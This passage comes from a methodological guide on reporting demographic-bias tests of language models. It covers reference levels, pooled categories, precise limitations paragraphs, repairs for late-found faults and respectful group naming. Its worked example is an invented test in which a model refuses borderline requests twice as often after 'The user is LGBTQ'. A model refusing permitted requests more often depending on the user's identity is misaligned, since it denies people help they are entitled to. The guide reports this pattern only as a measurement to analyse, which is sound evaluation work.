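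| Refusals per level, out of 200 | Unchanged 20, male 20, female 20, LGBTQ 40, educated 20, uneducated 28 |
| Differences, with 95% intervals | LGBTQ and male: 10 points (5 to 15); uneducated and educated: 4 points (0 to 8) |
| Pooled groups | All those in the acronym; separate results impossible |
| Model | Exact version, settings, dates, and whether through an app or a developer interface |

The reference level is the category with which the authors compare the others, and a figure can change greatly depending on which one they choose. In the study of fictional workers, the odds that the model made a secretary a woman were 8.2 times the odds for an artist, but only 1.1 times the odds for a nurse. The figure of 8.2 would mean little if the authors did not name the artist as the reference level.

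A test with several cues needs a separate row of results for each, since cues for the same group can produce different results. The complete list of prompts should be in a public file. Weeber and colleagues publish all the information about their benchmark for reuse. They also state that each of their personas has only one demographic characteristic, because testing every combination would take too much computation. Readers therefore know that the results can't show interactions between characteristics.

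### The limitations paragraph, twice

A typical first draft for the invented test might read:

> We considered only a few demographic categories, and gender, sexuality and education are complex. Our results may not generalize to all populations. Future work should explore a wider range of identities.

All of this is true, but it would fit almost any paper, and it doesn't help a reader decide which result to doubt. A more exact version is longer:

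We set out to vary the user's gender, sexual orientation and education, but "LGBTQ" names several groups that differ in orientation, transgender status or both, and their members can also be male or female. We cannot say which of these groups the model would refuse more often if the prompt named it alone. The increase for any one group could be larger or smaller than the 10 points we measured for "LGBTQ", and some of those 10 points may be due to the acronym itself. No prompt specifically described a non-binary, straight or cisgender user. "Educated" and "uneducated" do not specify a level of schooling, and "uneducated" is also an insult, so the 4-point difference may overstate the effect of having few qualifications. Few people describe themselves in any of these words, so we do not estimate refusal rates for real users. We conclude only that the model refused twice as many of these requests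 after "The user is LGBTQ" as after "The user is male" or "The user is female".

The title and abstract then have to match:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Language models discriminate against LGBTQ and less educated users | A language model refuses more borderline requests after "The user is LGBTQ" |
| Abstract | The model refused LGBTQ people twice as often as men and women. It also refused less educated people more often. | The model refused 20% of 200 borderline requests after "The user is LGBTQ" and 10% after "The user is male" or "The user is female". The acronym covers several groups, so this result does not apply to any one of them. Refusals after "uneducated" (14%) and "educated" (10%) did not clearly differ. |

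The new title is less exciting, but someone who reads only the title will not learn anything false. The same wording should go into figure captions, the description of any published dataset and the press release.

### Faults found late

Evaluators often notice a problem with the categories only after they have collected the answers. Some problems need no new data, while others remain however many prompts the evaluator adds:

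| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The paper says "cis men", but the prompts said "man" | Relabel |
| The average counts non-binary answers as 0.5 | Reanalyse: count them separately |
| The averages leave out refusals | Reanalyse: report refusals for each level |
| The analysis pooled groups that had separate prompts | Reanalyse: report each group |
| The prompt itself said "LGBTQ" | New prompts that name each group |
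| There is no baseline, or no "straight" to compare with "gay" | New prompts |
| The human figures cover only men and women | Narrow the claim |
| The model is no longer available | Narrow the claim |
| The conclusion is about real users, but the evaluator invented the prompts | Narrow the claim |

Reanalysis can leave very little data for each group, as it would in the mental-health study that spread 50 questions over five identities. Heidari and colleagues advise against analysing gender after the fact when the design is too weak for meaningful conclusions. They also want authors to publish each group's raw data so that others can combine them with data from elsewhere. An evaluator with so little data can report the five sets of counts without testing for differences between them.

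New prompts are easy to run, but the model may have changed since the first round. Bolzoni and Capraro faced this problem when a US government order suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, halfway through their questions about torture. When access returned in July, they collected 25 new answers to each question and compared them with the 25 they already had. The answers about a woman were identical, and those about a man did not differ significantly, so Bolzoni and Capraro combined the two rounds.

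An evaluator who adds levels later can similarly rerun some of the original prompts at the same time. If the results match the old ones, the new levels can be added to the original data. Otherwise, every level needs rerunning. In the invented test, describing six specific users, such as a gay man and a straight man, for all 200 requests would take 1,200 prompts, as many as the original test.

Other faults lie outside the prompts. The US labour statistics have no category for non-binary workers, so a comparison with those statistics can only cover men and women, however many stories are added. Similarly, more invented requests cannot show what LGBTQ people write to a chatbot. A later study could collect real conversations, but until then the claim can only be about the wording of the invented requests.

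### Naming the groups

Respectful wording is usually also accurate. "Men, women and transgender people" implies that transgender people are neither men nor women, which insults most of them and misdescribes the levels of the variable. "Cisgender and transgender men and women" avoids both problems if the prompts used those words. Calling straight users "normal" or "neutral" is also disrespectful, and it confuses prompts that state an orientation with baseline prompts that state none.

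Authors have to print the exact strings they used, even rude ones, but they don't have to adopt the wording in their own prose. In the invented test, the methods section should quote "The user is uneducated". The discussion can then refer to "prompts that called the user uneducated". It should not switch to "people without a high school diploma", which is more polite but describes a level the test never used.

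*Beyond the binary* (2024), an audit of research on speech technology, checks whether papers define gender or sex, whether the definition goes beyond two categories, whether they distinguish sex from gender, and whether they mention perceived gender, meaning the gender a listener would guess. The same four questions work for prompt tests. The last one matters when the cue is a first name. "Users with names that are usually women's" is clumsier than "women", but it describes what the model received.

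Readers also need to know who chose the words and who judged the answers. Batzner and colleagues recommend that authors describe how their backgrounds may have shaped the study. None of the 63 papers in their review did this. Such a statement can alert readers to a blind spot, but it doesn't correct a bad category. It is more useful to have people from the groups concerned read the prompts before the test, and to report the resulting changes.

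The same applies to judgements about the answers. In their study of job suggestions, Kotek and colleagues report that 18 native English speakers in Western Europe decided which answers contained a stereotype, with one person judging each answer. They also acknowledge the annotators' Western perspective. Readers can then treat the rate of stereotyped answers about, say, Muslim trans women as reflecting the judgement of these annotators, who may not have noticed the same stereotypes as Muslim trans women would.
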